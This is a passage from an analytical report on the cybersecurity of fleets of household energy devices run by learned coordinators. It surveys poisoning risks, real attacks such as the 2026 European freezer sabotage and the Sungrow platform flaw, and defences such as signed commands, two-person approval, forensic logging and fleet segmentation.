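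Stronger attacks keep appearing. *XFED* (2026) describes one that targets models already using robust averaging and doesn't require the hostile participants to work together. Mobile phone networks provide some encouraging evidence about defences. *Distributed Attacks over Federated Reinforcement Learning-enabled Cell Sleep Control* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of learned controllers that put transmitters to sleep to save energy. Poisoning and backdoor attacks reduced the savings, but a modified version of Krum prevented this better than the original.

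Agah and colleagues note that federated learning dilutes the effect of one compromised participant but gives attackers more places to attack. For an aggregator that already collects its customers' readings, federated learning would probably add more risk of poisoning than it removes, though privacy may still be a good reason to use it.

### Protecting the training process

A company could start by recording where each piece of training data came from and deciding which sources may influence the policy. Sánchez and colleagues recommend controlling sources in this way and checking that the data are legitimate. Provenance records can't show that a reading is true, since a genuine battery with a valid identity may still report a false charge level. They are more useful after the company discovers tampering with, for example, one model of charger, because it can then find every record from those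 chargers and retrain the policy without that data.

The company can also remove suspicious data before training. Gunn and colleagues' defence finds the sequences of data that most influence the pricing program's learning and deletes them. This suits their attack, which gives a few controllers outsized influence. But data from a rare cold spell may also be very influential, and a coordinator trained without it could handle the next cold spell badly. The defence could also miss backdoor data, which need not be especially influential.

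Other detection methods need a sample of data known to be clean. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes one, De-Pois, which trains a second model on clean samples and uses it to identify poisoned ones. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a company with a corrupt simulator has no clean data to compare against. They found no existing defence that applies directly to their attack. For now they advise using simulators that are open-source or built in-house, so that the company can read the code, though they admit that this may not reveal everything. Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem, because it prepares a policy for altered observations and conditions but doesn't clean its training data.

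Staged release means trying a new policy on a small group of homes before giving it to the whole fleet. None of these poisoning studies tests it, so its benefits are inferred. It should catch a policy that wastes money or leaves cars empty, and repeating the trial after each retraining would also have caught the delayed decline that Yu and colleagues produced. It is weak against a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until the trial is over to trigger it. Still, it limits the damage from early failures and gives the company time to compare the new policy's commands with the old one's.

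If a company finds poisoning, the surest remedy is to discard the policy and train a new one on trusted data. To do that, it needs dated copies of its records and simulator that an intruder on the live platform can't change. It also needs to know roughly when the poisoning began, because a policy trained on data from after that date could learn the same fault. Using much older data than necessary would train the policy on a fleet with different devices and tariffs. Until the new policy is ready, the company could run the fleet on a conventional optimiser or a fixed timetable.

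The evidence for most of these defences is thin. Agah and colleagues found that studies of poisoning in power grids propose defences less often than studies of false inputs do. The attack results are also hard to check. Sánchez and colleagues surveyed 34 studies of attacks on learned grid systems. Only four supplied the attack code, and the reviewers could fully confirm the results of just one.

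## Has anyone seized a large group of connected devices?

No public report describes an attacker taking over a fleet of household energy devices and using it against a grid, but attackers have seized other connected equipment in large numbers. In October 2026, attackers sabotaged the refrigeration of about 700 French shops in one night.

In the French case, the attackers broke into the devices directly. A device breach like this usually works because the device is exposed to the internet and poorly protected. The attacker has to repeat it for every device, whereas a platform takeover needs only one break-in. Some of the most alarming news stories are about flaws that a researcher found and reported, with no sign that anyone else had used them.

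### The French supermarkets

The attack took place on the night of 11 to 12 October. The main official account is *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), by the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber, which brings together France's cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the military's cyber command and the intelligence services. The centre counts about 700 affected retail sites, from chains including Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché, and knows of other victims such as small butchers and a slaughterhouse. The first press reports gave a lower figure of about 400 stores. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, cites a broadcaster's count of about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores.

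The attackers used the freezers' normal defrost function, which periodically warms them for a short time to melt the ice inside. According to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026), the attackers made the defrosting continuous and set the target temperature to 50°C. *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (Leicester and Corder, 2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, though probably not in every cabinet.

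Shops had to throw away their fresh and frozen food. Intermarché alone reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a day, but the French broadcaster BFMTV put the damage from the attack at several million.

In addition to the lost food, the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber attributes at least 15 fires to the changed settings. A fire would be more dangerous in a home, where people sleep near the equipment. But car chargers and home batteries have their own protective electronics, and the French fires don't show how well those would work.

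The break-in seems to have been easy. Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reports that ANSSI ruled out a sophisticated attack and pointed to basic security failings. The controllers were reachable from the internet and came from several manufacturers. The security company Claroty had already shown that an intruder could make one type of controller made by Danfoss stop cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. Nobody has established whether the October attackers used that weakness.

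Before the French attack, Danfoss had warned its customers in 2025 about earlier attacks through its controllers, on Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine and on 40 stores in Israel. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) also reports signs of preparation shortly before the attack.

France blames the attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Investigators found that the attackers' servers had also been used to scout a type of control equipment common in small energy and water plants, with techniques they associate with the unit. They also found traces of Farsi, and a propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack the next day. Anyone can plant traces of a language, and an outlet can publicise somebody else's attack, so the shared servers are probably the strongest evidence.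 *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor has opened an investigation and requested international arrest warrants. Iran, which routinely denies such operations, had not responded by the evening of 9 November.

### The second wave

Three weeks after the French attack, in the early hours of 2 November, freezers in several other countries began to heat up. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports more than 50 affected stores in Belgium, a "limited number" in Sweden and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The Dutch figure soon rose to at least 17 companies, according to *Danfoss er igen involveret i cyberangreb* (Jyllands-Posten, 2026), which also reports Danfoss's confirmation that the attack involved its systems. A week later,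 the list of affected countries had grown to at least 11.

The National Cyber Security Centre called the national impact of the cyber attacks on fridges and freezers in Britain "minimal", according to Reynolds and Davis (2026) in *UK meat processing firms hit amid fridge and freezer cyber attacks*. Xinhua's *British food supply chain businesses affected by cyberattack* (2026) describes three cases among meat suppliers. In one, refrigeration units reached temperatures as high as 100°C, but the units were empty and the companies lost no food.

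The attackers also changed settings at three sites of the French blood service. *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service's monitoring and alarms caught the change quickly. Staff regained control of some cold rooms and moved the contents of others, and the service reported no loss of blood products. The shops and the blood service suffered the same kind of interference, so early detection probably explains much of the difference in the damage. If a controller can report false temperatures, as in Claroty's demonstration, the alarm needs its own thermometer. For a household fleet, the electricity meter could provide a similar independent check, because it measures what a charger draws regardless of what the charger reports.

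Repairs were slow because much of the equipment was old. Danfoss and a second manufacturer, Copeland, had said after the French attack that the devices were mainly discontinued products that no longer received security updates. Sabcobel, a Belgian installation company, began sending out technicians at one in the morning. It found about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages, and said they needed physical changes as well as new software. Heat pumps and solar equipment also stay in homes for many years. An aggregator would need months to send a technician to each of 100,000 homes.

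The French government's report does not cover the second wave. The method was similar, but no authority had publicly named the attackers by 9 November.

### Did the electricity grid notice?

No grid operator appears to have published anything about electricity demand during either wave, and the French report does not mention it. That makes a serious disturbance unlikely, since operators normally investigate those, but a small change would have been indistinguishable from ordinary variation in demand.

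It is also unclear whether electricity demand rose or fell. Many freezers defrost with electric heaters, which would add to demand, but their compressors may stop at the same time. Other systems defrost with hot gas from the compressor. A rebound probably followed when the shops switched their cooling back on, but no measurements of it are public either.

The simulated attacks on grid frequency assume that all the devices change their demand within seconds. The French attackers had all night, and the published accounts do not establish how close together the controllers switched. The accounts do show that an attacker can make equipment from several manufacturers, at hundreds of sites, do the same harmful thing on the same night, but that is well short of changing a large amount of demand at a chosen moment.

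### Attacks on energy equipment

The table lists the cases that come closest to a takeover of an energy fleet. They include one flaw that a researcher reported and one outage that may not have been an attack.

| Case | What somebody reached | What they did | Effect on electricity supply | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, February 2022 | The management network of a satellite internet service | Disabled tens of thousands of modems | Wind turbines lost remote monitoring but kept running | Company accounts |
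| Deye, November 2024 | Solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere | Switched them off | Owners lost output; effect on grids unknown | Press reports |
| Poland, December 2025 | Control equipment at wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant | Erased data and damaged equipment | None | Official accounts |
| French hydroelectric plants, October 2026 | Control equipment at small plants | Interfered with it, with moderate effects | No outage reported | Official account |
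| Sungrow, 2026 | Administrator accounts for solar systems and batteries | Reported the flaw to the company | None | Researcher and company |
| Chile, since August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | One solar plant offline | No official confirmation of the cause |

The Polish attack is the best-documented one on energy sites. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the attackers got in through vulnerable internet-facing equipment, ran data-erasing software, and damaged remote terminal units, which pass measurements and commands between a site and the control room. Without these units, the network operators could no longer monitor or control the affected plants. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, found that more than 30 wind and solar farms were attacked but kept producing electricity, and that the heat and power plant kept supplying its almost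 half a million customers.

So the attackers disrupted control of the plants, but the plants kept supplying power. If the grid had needed them to reduce their output that day, the operators would have had to find another way to do it. An aggregator could face the same problem after an attack that only damaged its platform. Its devices would keep working on their last settings or their own timers, but it could no longer use them to help the grid.

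Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) reports on a study of the Polish attack by SektorCERT, a Danish cybersecurity centre for critical sectors. Jørgen Christensen of the trade association Green Power Denmark blames weak passwords and missing software updates at small sites. Brian Vad Mathiesen, a professor of energy planning at Aalborg University, thinks a coordinated attack on enough solar installations could cause local power cuts. According to Evertiq, a national blackout caused by an attack on private solar panels is not considered likely, which fits the simulations in which protections worked.

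The interference with the French hydroelectric plants matters mainly because the group behind it was apparently also targeting supermarket refrigeration at the same time. The Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber considers the interference part of the supermarket attack.

The Chilean case can't support any conclusion yet. A solar plant can stay offline for months because of a fault, a fire or a commercial dispute, and no authority has confirmed that an attacker caused this outage.

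### Breaking into the platform

The clearest example of a platform takeover is an attack on satellite modems. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the management network of a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat, they then sent ordinary management commands to a large number of home modems at once, overwriting part of the modems' memory and leaving them unable to connect. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines that relied on the service, although the turbines kept generating power.

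A takeover of a fleet of household devices would work the same way. The modems accepted commands from the network that managed them, so the attackers did not have to break into any of them. The incident also shows that a company may be unable to repair the damage remotely.

A smaller French case had a better outcome. In July 2024, according to the Centre de Coordination des Crises Cyber, a different Iranian unit broke into a company that managed video screens and tried to show images condemning Israeli athletes at the Paris Olympics. The attackers could have targeted all of the company's customers, but investigators discovered the break-in before any image appeared. They found traces of it going back at least several days. An aggregator might also have time to notice an intruder, unless the intruder acted immediately.

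The case closest to household energy is a flaw in the cloud platform of Sungrow, a Chinese manufacturer of inverters. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Sungrow's customers, installers and staff all manage the equipment through this one platform. *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) describes how Marlon Starkloff of the German security company Jakkaru found the flaw, which was in the login and let him into accounts without their passwords. He started with ordinary customer accounts, then got into the accounts of German solar companies and finally those of Sungrow's administrators.

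An administrator could start, stop and install new software on every inverter and battery in a region. About 470,000 systems were connected in Europe. Nearly 250,000 of them were in Germany, with a combined peak output of 7.8 gigawatts. That is about 31 kilowatts per German system, several times the size of a typical rooftop installation, so much of the capacity must belong to farms, businesses and solar parks. A screenshot from late August showed 17.59 gigawatts of output across Europe at that moment, while the continental grid holds reserves for a sudden loss of three gigawatts.

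The comparison explains why Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called the case critical. It does not show that an intruder could have cut all that power at once, since nobody has tested how quickly so many inverters would respond to commands. At night there would have been no solar output to cut, but the intruder could still have accessed the batteries.

Sungrow closed the flaw within a day of Jakkaru's report. The company told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that, according to its internal findings, nobody else had exploited the flaw. Outsiders can't check this claim, but there is no evidence against it. Sungrow did not answer questions about the extent of the problem or whether it had informed authorities and customers.

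Sungrow ran separate servers for Europe, China, Australia and the rest of the world. All four used the same login software, so all four had the flaw.

The Deye case involved no known break-in. In November 2024, inverters made by Deye, a Chinese company, stopped working in the United States and some other countries and displayed a notice that they were not authorised for use there. Reuters reported in 2025 that the inverters had been disabled from China, and that the incident led to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American inverter supplier. Reuters could not determine how many inverters were affected or whether the shutdown affected any grid.

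### Did the attackers use AI?

Officials have linked AI to the general rise in attacks, but not to any of the intrusions above. Katrien Eggers of the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium said in November 2026 that her agency had seen a huge rise over the previous six months in vulnerabilities that attackers had found and exploited with AI. The agency did not yet know whether AI played a part in the attacks on freezers. Søren Maigaard, the head of SektorCERT, also considers AI one of the reasons the threat is changing fast.

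ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), a general survey, has a section on the capabilities attackers gain from AI. No official assessment devoted to AI-assisted intrusion into energy systems seems to be public. The supermarket attackers would hardly have needed AI, given the basic failings that ANSSI found. But AI could help attackers a great deal with flaws like Sungrow's, which take skill to find and give access to a whole platform at once.

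### Keeping intruders out of accounts

After the October attack, ANSSI told shops to install updates, change passwords, and reconnect their refrigerators only through a protected network or a virtual private network, which checks a user's identity before letting any traffic reach the device. These steps address device breaches, but protecting a platform takes more, because its administrators need a way to connect to it and their accounts are far more useful to an attacker.

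The strongest common form of login uses a physical security key or a passkey stored on a phone or computer. The platform sends a random number, and the key signs that number and the website's address with a secret that never leaves the device. The platform then checks the signature. A thief who has only the administrator's password can't produce this signature. If a fake website tricks the administrator into logging in, the signature contains the wrong address and the real platform rejects it.

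A stronger login would not necessarily have stopped Starkloff, because the flaw was in the software that checked the login. If that software can skip the password check, it may skip the security key check too. A second system has to make its own check, preferably just before any powerful command is sent.

It also helps to limit what each account can do. Jakkaru recommends that manufacturers put customers and administrators on separate platforms, so that someone who breaks into a customer's account can't use it to reach administrator controls. An aggregator could likewise let its support staff restart one household's charger but not a thousand.

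### Signed commands

Devices can also check commands themselves. The company keeps a private key, and each device holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. For a command m, the company calculates

s = Sign(private key, m)

and sends both m and s. The device acts only if

Verify(public key, m, s) = true

Changing even one character of the command makes the check fail. The command should also include its target device, an expiry time, and a serial number higher than the last. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine command to start charging and send it again the next evening.

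Signatures are especially useful when a command passes through several companies. If Kraken signed its commands and the car checked the signature, an intruder in the carmaker's cloud service could block or delay commands but could not forge them.

The protection depends on where the private key is kept. An attacker who takes over a server that holds the key can sign any command. Companies can store the key in a separate hardware module that signs commands without revealing it, but this helps little if the module signs whatever the server requests. The module needs its own rules, such as a limit on how many devices may receive the same instruction within a minute.

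Software updates need a separate key, since an intruder who can replace a device's software can remove the signature check. A manufacturer can't add signature checks to a discontinued controller that no longer receives updates, and cheap devices may lack the hardware to store keys safely.

### Approval by two people

For the most powerful actions, a company can require two people to approve, each with their own key. An invented example shows the benefit. Suppose ten employees can approve a software update for the whole fleet, and an attacker has a 2% chance each year of stealing any one employee's key. If one approval is enough, the chance that the attacker obtains it within a year is

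1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If the update needs two approvals, the attacker has to steal at least two keys, and the chance is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 1.6%

The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, but one infected program on every employee's laptop could steal several keys together. An employee who approves requests without reading them adds no protection. The check also has to happen outside the platform, in the devices or the signing module, because an intruder who controls the platform's software could otherwise report two approvals that nobody gave.

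Two-person approval can't work for every routine command, because Green Mountain Power's batteries respond within seconds and a coordinator may issue thousands of instructions an hour. It can work for rare changes, namely software updates, new administrators, new policies, and changes to the limits within which the coordinator works automatically.

Emergency stops are harder to design. If the coordinator behaves dangerously overnight, waiting for a second person to approve the stop could make matters worse. But stopping a large fleet suddenly changes supply or demand, and an intruder with Sungrow's administrator rights could have ordered such a stop. A reasonable compromise would let one person block new commands immediately but require two to switch the devices off.

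Logins, signatures and double approval all establish who sent a command. They would not have helped Deye inverter owners if the manufacturer itself gave the order. They also do not stop a policy that is acting on false prices, because its commands come from the right server and carry a valid signature.

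## Does learning add danger beyond that of ordinary remote control?

Learning probably adds some danger, but less than remote control itself does. Simulations support the claim that attackers can also compromise a learned coordinator through its training. Only indirect evidence suggests that a learned coordinator's errors are harder to predict, or that a copied policy would fail in every home at once. The claim that an attack could be mistaken for poor tuning is mostly inference, and it applies to conventional programs too. No published experiment appears to run the same attack against a learned and a conventional coordinator of the same fleet, so the comparison relies on separate studies.

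### One fleet, two programs

Suppose one company runs 10,000 car chargers with a learned policy, and another runs an identical fleet with an optimiser that plans each night from a forecast. A takeover would do the same harm to both, since an intruder who can send commands doesn't need a learned model. If a company's logins are weak, replacing its policy with an optimiser would do very little to protect its customers.

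False inputs also affect programs with and without machine learning. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, simulated a battery controller that used no machine learning. Each hour it decided how much to charge or discharge based on a forecast of electricity demand. Its penalty score rose when the battery strayed from half full and when it charged or discharged heavily. With real demand data from an American utility, small forecast errors chosen to do the most damage raised the score by 85% on average. Errors ten times as large raised it by 8,500%, far more than random errors of the same size did. The score doesn't measure electricity bills, but these increases show that the controller relied too heavily on its forecast.

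A learned policy may even handle bad forecasts better than a conventional controller. *Should we use model-free or model-based control?* (2024) compared reinforcement learning with conventional predictive control of a battery and found that forecast errors drastically worsened the conventional method's decisions, though the learned method needed much more data.

The two programs differ more in what poisoning can do to them. Poisoning can distort an optimiser's forecast but not its written constraints, whereas it can change a learned coordinator's decision rule. This is the best-supported part of the case against learning, although none of the experiments described earlier involved poisoning a coordinator of household devices.

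### Are a learned coordinator's errors harder to predict?

For the simplest conventional controller, an engineer can calculate the worst case in advance. Li and colleagues proved that

largest possible rise in cost = λ × δ²

where δ is the overall size of the forecast error and λ is a number that follows from the battery model and the cost score. This is why errors ten times as large did a hundred times the damage. The corresponding limit for learned policies, described earlier, is usually too loose to rule anything out.

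The formula does not apply when the controller has limits on its commands, as any real one would, so Li and colleagues had to approximate the worst case. The largest forecast errors pushed the battery's commands to the permitted maximum but not past it.

Conventional optimisers can behave erratically too. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) describes many identical batteries facing several hours with the same price. If one hour becomes even slightly cheaper, all the batteries move their charging to it. Once electricity retailers expect this and buy accordingly, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries move again.

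Learned policies have surprised their designers in harmless ways. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads* (2023), simulated air conditioners learned to coordinate by switching on and off in repeating cycles. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) trained several programs to trade electricity for 1,200 simulated homes with solar panels and batteries. Two of them charged the batteries at midday and discharged them in the evening, while two others sold the energy initially stored in the batteries and then kept them almost empty. A policy's behaviour is evidently hard to predict from its reward, but this doesn't establish that its mistakes are worse than an optimiser's.

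A policy that can take only small actions may do little harm even if nobody can predict it. Suppose each of the 10,000 chargers can change its power by at most half a kilowatt every five minutes. The fleet's demand could then change by at most 5 megawatts per step. Going from zero to the full 70 megawatts would take 14 steps, or more than an hour, which gives a grid's reserves plenty of time to respond. The restriction would also make the fleet useless for services that need a response within seconds, and it would not prevent slow harm such as higher bills or an overloaded street transformer. Fixed power levels, which helped against small false inputs, don't limit the size of a change.

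### One policy in every home

Copying a single policy across many homes is an ordinary design. In the air-conditioning study, the researchers trained their best policies on 10 or 20 simulated houses and ran them on up to 1,000. The policies followed the grid's signal more closely with 1,000 houses than with 50, so copying has benefits, but it also spreads any fault in the policy to every house.

Faults in conventional software spread the same way, as when a shared setting made the Virginian data centres disconnect together. Giving homes different policies may not help much, since Pan and colleagues found that an adversary trained against one learned grid controller also did well against others. But homes that share a policy may not all make the same mistake in the same hour, because their circumstances differ. No experiment has measured how much of a household fleet would fail together, though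 researchers have measured how far healthy devices already act together by accident.

### Synchrony without an attacker

The best field evidence comes from Alberta, where Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, randomly divided 202 electric cars into three groups. Owners in the first group earned 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home during off-peak hours, which included 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Owners in the second group earned the same rate at any hour but let a central program schedule their charging around the time they needed to leave. The third group was the control.

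Few of the cars shared a real transformer, so the researchers assigned them to imaginary ones in groups of ten and calculated how often, and by how much, each group would have exceeded its transformer's capacity.

| | Off-peak reward | Central scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in peak hours, compared with before | about 70% lower | about 66% lower |
| Overload in off-peak hours, compared with before | 133% higher | no significant change |
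| Average maximum demand, compared with control group | 24% higher | 17% lower |

The reward worked as intended in the evening but moved the problem to the night, because the owners and their charging apps responded to the same cheap hours. No attack or policy learning was involved.

Central scheduling kept the cars from charging all at once, and owners overrode it in fewer than 1% of sessions. It did so by commanding many cars, the same ability that makes a takeover dangerous. More cars left the centrally scheduled group than the others, partly because of a password problem that mostly affected Teslas. Bailey and colleagues note that real neighbours may have more similar routines than their randomly grouped drivers, and so overload a transformer more often.

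Home batteries and thermostats show the same pattern. Hirth lists a British randomised trial with 708 battery installations in low-income homes, where electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The homes' demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% higher than their evening peak before the batteries were installed. S&P Global (2022) describes a Cornell University study of 2,200 New York customers of ecobee, whose thermostats turned up the heating before people woke. In a city with many electric heat pumps, this could create a new morning peak. Utility Dive quotes the researcher as saying this isn't a problem yet because heat pumps are still uncommon.

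Learned controllers can also create new peaks in demand. In *Continuous Multiagent Control using Collective Behavior Entropy for Large-Scale Home Energy Management* (2020), simulated households learned to charge their cars when the price was low, and together created a peak just after midnight. Adding a term for the group's behaviour to the training lowered the peak by 38.4% compared with the same method without it, so the fault was in what the designers had rewarded.

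Most simulations probably exaggerate these accidental peaks. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 38 simulations of cars that respond to prices and found that 34 treated the price as fixed. In a real market, heavy charging in a cheap hour raises the price of that hour, which makes other hours more attractive. Hirth also simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that could charge and discharge in response to the wholesale price. A second simulation covered home batteries.

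| Half the households have | Change in local peak, fixed prices | Change in local peak, prices that respond |
|---|---|---|
| a price-responsive car | 260% higher | 5% higher |
| a home battery | 83% higher | 6% lower |

The figures for cars exclude the growth in demand simply from driving on electricity. With that growth included, the rise in the battery paper is 24% instead of 5%. In the battery simulation, responsive prices also cut the time all the batteries spent charging or discharging together at full power from 169 hours a year to 7.

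*PowerMarketJax* found the same effect in its smaller market. One household that charged its battery at midday and discharged it in the evening gained about €1.13 a day. The gain shrank as other households copied the schedule, and became a loss once about 210 to 240 of the 1,200 households followed the schedule.

Hirth's result depends on cars and batteries being spread evenly over the country, because a national price hardly responds to one wealthy suburb where every house has a charger. It also depends on retailers anticipating how their customers' devices will react, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. The result doesn't apply to the Alberta experiment, where the cheap hours were fixed in advance.

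A false price would bypass the correction. If an attacker makes an expensive hour look cheap to a fleet, the extra charging raises the true market price, but the cars keep responding to the false one. The fixed-price simulations are therefore probably a better guide to a falsified feed than to normal operation, although Hirth didn't study attacks. This would be true of both a learned policy and an optimiser.

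### Telling an attack from a fault

Healthy fleets can synchronise by accident, so a sudden peak reveals very little about its cause. Rafael Narezzi, the head of Centrii, makes a similar point about large batteries in an interview with Zorz. Grid operators pay for these batteries to switch from charging to discharging in under a second, so a hostile swing can look identical to a profitable one in the control room. Narezzi suggests looking for batteries that amplify a disturbance when they should damp it, at several sites that share only a platform and have no recorded change to their settings. That seems a sensible place to start, but a badly tuned controller can also do this, and Narezzi cites no test of the method.

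None of this requires a learned coordinator. Learning might make the problem worse because no written rule specifies what the coordinator should have done. An engineer who sees an optimiser break one of its constraints knows something is wrong. But if a learned policy charges 10,000 cars at an odd hour, the engineer may not be able to tell whether it has been compromised or has learned something useful about tomorrow's prices.

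The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows that even an accident can be hard to investigate. A panel of 49 experts took almost eleven months to produce its final report. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel blamed a combination of many factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. An earlier report had already drawn on more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) notes that the panel still couldn't determine why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no usable fault recordings.

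Physical measurements alone are often not enough to tell an equipment fault from a cyberattack. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three records of the same event: the measurement made at the equipment, the message sent across the network, and the value logged by the control software. If all three agree and the value is abnormal, an equipment fault is more likely. If the message differs from the measurement, somebody may have altered it on the way. The method also traces how the software calculated its commands from its inputs. A normal input followed by an abnormal result suggests somebody tampered with the program while it was running.

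Ahsan and colleagues tested this method in five case studies using events they constructed, including one that explores how it can reach the wrong conclusion. An analyst still has to pick out the relevant events and judge the cause. An attacker who falsifies a reading inside the device would leave three matching records, so the attack would look like a fault.

For a learned coordinator, investigators would also need to rerun the policy. The comparisons below follow from how such a system works, and nobody seems to have tested them on a household fleet.

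| Comparison | What a mismatch could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logged inputs with market prices and electricity meters | False inputs | Faulty sensor or late data |
| Commands sent with those the policy gives when rerun on the logged inputs | Takeover | Software error or a manual override |
| Commands sent with those the devices received | Tampering on the way | Lost connection |
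| Policy in use with the approved copy | Replaced policy | Unrecorded update |
| Policy's choices with those of an optimiser given the same inputs | Poisoning | Poor training, or a better idea |

The last comparison, with the optimiser, is the weakest because a good policy's choices should sometimes differ from the optimiser's. Comparing the policy with one retrained on trusted data would give stronger evidence, but even clean training runs can produce policies that behave differently. The other comparisons work about as well for a conventional program, and an optimiser is equally easy to rerun.

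Rerunning a policy requires its exact version, every input it received and, if it chooses among actions at random, the random numbers it used. Storing all this would not be expensive. With 31 inputs per home, as in the battery experiment described earlier, hourly records from 100,000 homes would take up about 110 gigabytes a year. The clocks that timestamp the logs have to agree, or investigators can't tell whether a command came before or after the change in frequency it supposedly caused. The company also needs a copy of the logs that an intruder on the platform can't edit.

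Collecting the records may be harder than storing them. Narezzi points out that the command logs belong to manufacturers and battery operators, perhaps a dozen of them, while the grid operator sees only the result. In a household fleet, the record of one command may be split between an aggregator, a carmaker's cloud service and a home charger.

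## Which limits still hold when the coordinator is hostile?

A limit works against a hostile coordinator only if the compromised part can't remove it. For example, a rule might stop a car charger from ever drawing more than 7 kilowatts. If the rule is in the coordinator's software, an intruder there can delete it. If it is in the charger's own software, the intruder has to replace that software too, which signed updates make harder. If the limit is a circuit breaker in the house, nobody can change it over the internet.

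A limit may therefore stop one kind of attack but not another. False inputs and poisoning leave the platform's other software intact, so a limit enforced by that software can still hold. After a takeover, only limits enforced outside the platform can be relied on.

| Limit | Where it survives a takeover | Effect on false inputs and poisoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Separate platforms with separate staff and software | Helps only if the segments also have separate data and training | Duplicate systems |
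| Caps on power and rate of change | Device or house wiring | Limits the harm to the cap | Slower response |
| Random delay | Device | Spreads out sudden changes | No use for services that need speed |
| Comfort and frequency limits | Device, with its own sensors | Limits how long or how far a device can misbehave | Less flexibility to sell |
| Safety filter | Device or a separate computer | Blocks bad commands if the filter's own data are true | Some good commands blocked |
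| Safe default | Device | Helps once the operator disconnects the coordinator | Lost savings |

### Dividing the fleet

Segmentation divides a fleet's control system into parts, so that one breach reaches only one of them. In an invented example, a company controls 3,000 megawatts on a grid with a secured loss of 1,000 megawatts. With four equal segments of 750 megawatts, the grid can withstand the sudden loss of one. If two fail together, the change is 1,500 megawatts and exceeds the secured loss. In general, to stay below a secured loss S when k segments fail at once, a fleet of power P needs

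number of segments > k × P / S

To survive any two failures, this company would need more than six segments, so at least seven.

P should be the largest change the fleet can make, which may be more than its rated power. A home battery that switches from charging at 5 kilowatts to discharging at 5 kilowatts changes the balance by 10 kilowatts, so a fleet of batteries may need about twice as many segments as you would calculate from its rated power. Losing even one 750-megawatt segment would leave little margin if a power station failed the same evening.

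### A German study of car charging

*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) estimates how many segments a real country might need. It combines the official register of public chargers with a reconstruction of the German transmission grid that has 585 nodes and 948 lines and transformers. The register lists 11,201 operators with a combined 6.6 gigawatts. The 20 largest hold 58% of that, and in the model the attacker can break into only those 20.

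They wrote the defender's problem as

minimise Σ bₒₛ, while keeping the worst-case number of overloads at or below 1

where bₒₛ is 1 if operator o uses segment s and 0 if it doesn't. They allowed one overload because operators run the grid to survive the loss of any single line or transformer. The imagined attacker knows everything about the grid and picks the segments and the changes in charging that overload the most equipment. Without any segmentation, the worst attack caused more than one overload in all four scenarios of demand and renewable output, even when the attacker had broken into only two operators.

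Kuroptev and colleagues then compared ways of dividing the operators into segments, using the most difficult scenario and an attacker who could break into ten segments. The simplest method caps each segment at 50 megawatts and spreads an operator's chargers evenly among its segments at every location. A more elaborate method finds the worst attack, splits the segments that attack used, and repeats until no attack causes more than one overload. The simple method needed 86 segments, 23% more than the 70 needed by the elaborate one. The researchers suggest the simple method may suit regulators, since it is probably easier to write into a rule and carry out.

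The 70 segments are not a proven minimum, because the exact method did not finish on this scenario within 100 rounds. It did finish on a small test grid with 24 nodes, where it needed six segments, compared with seven for the elaborate method and ten for the simple one. In Germany, the simple method could therefore need over 23% more segments than the true minimum.

Grouping each operator's chargers by area did worse. One version reached 113 segments after ten rounds and still allowed more than one overload, because breaching one segment gave the attacker control of much of the charging in one area. An aggregator might well choose regional segments because they are easy to organise, but spreading each segment across the country seems better for protecting lines.

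The 50-megawatt figure doesn't carry over directly to household fleets. The study covers public chargers and assumes that they are unusually busy and that every charging car can feed power back to the grid. It also keeps the total change in demand small enough for the grid's fast reserves to cover, so it measures overloaded lines and can't show how segmentation affects grid frequency.

### What separates one segment from another

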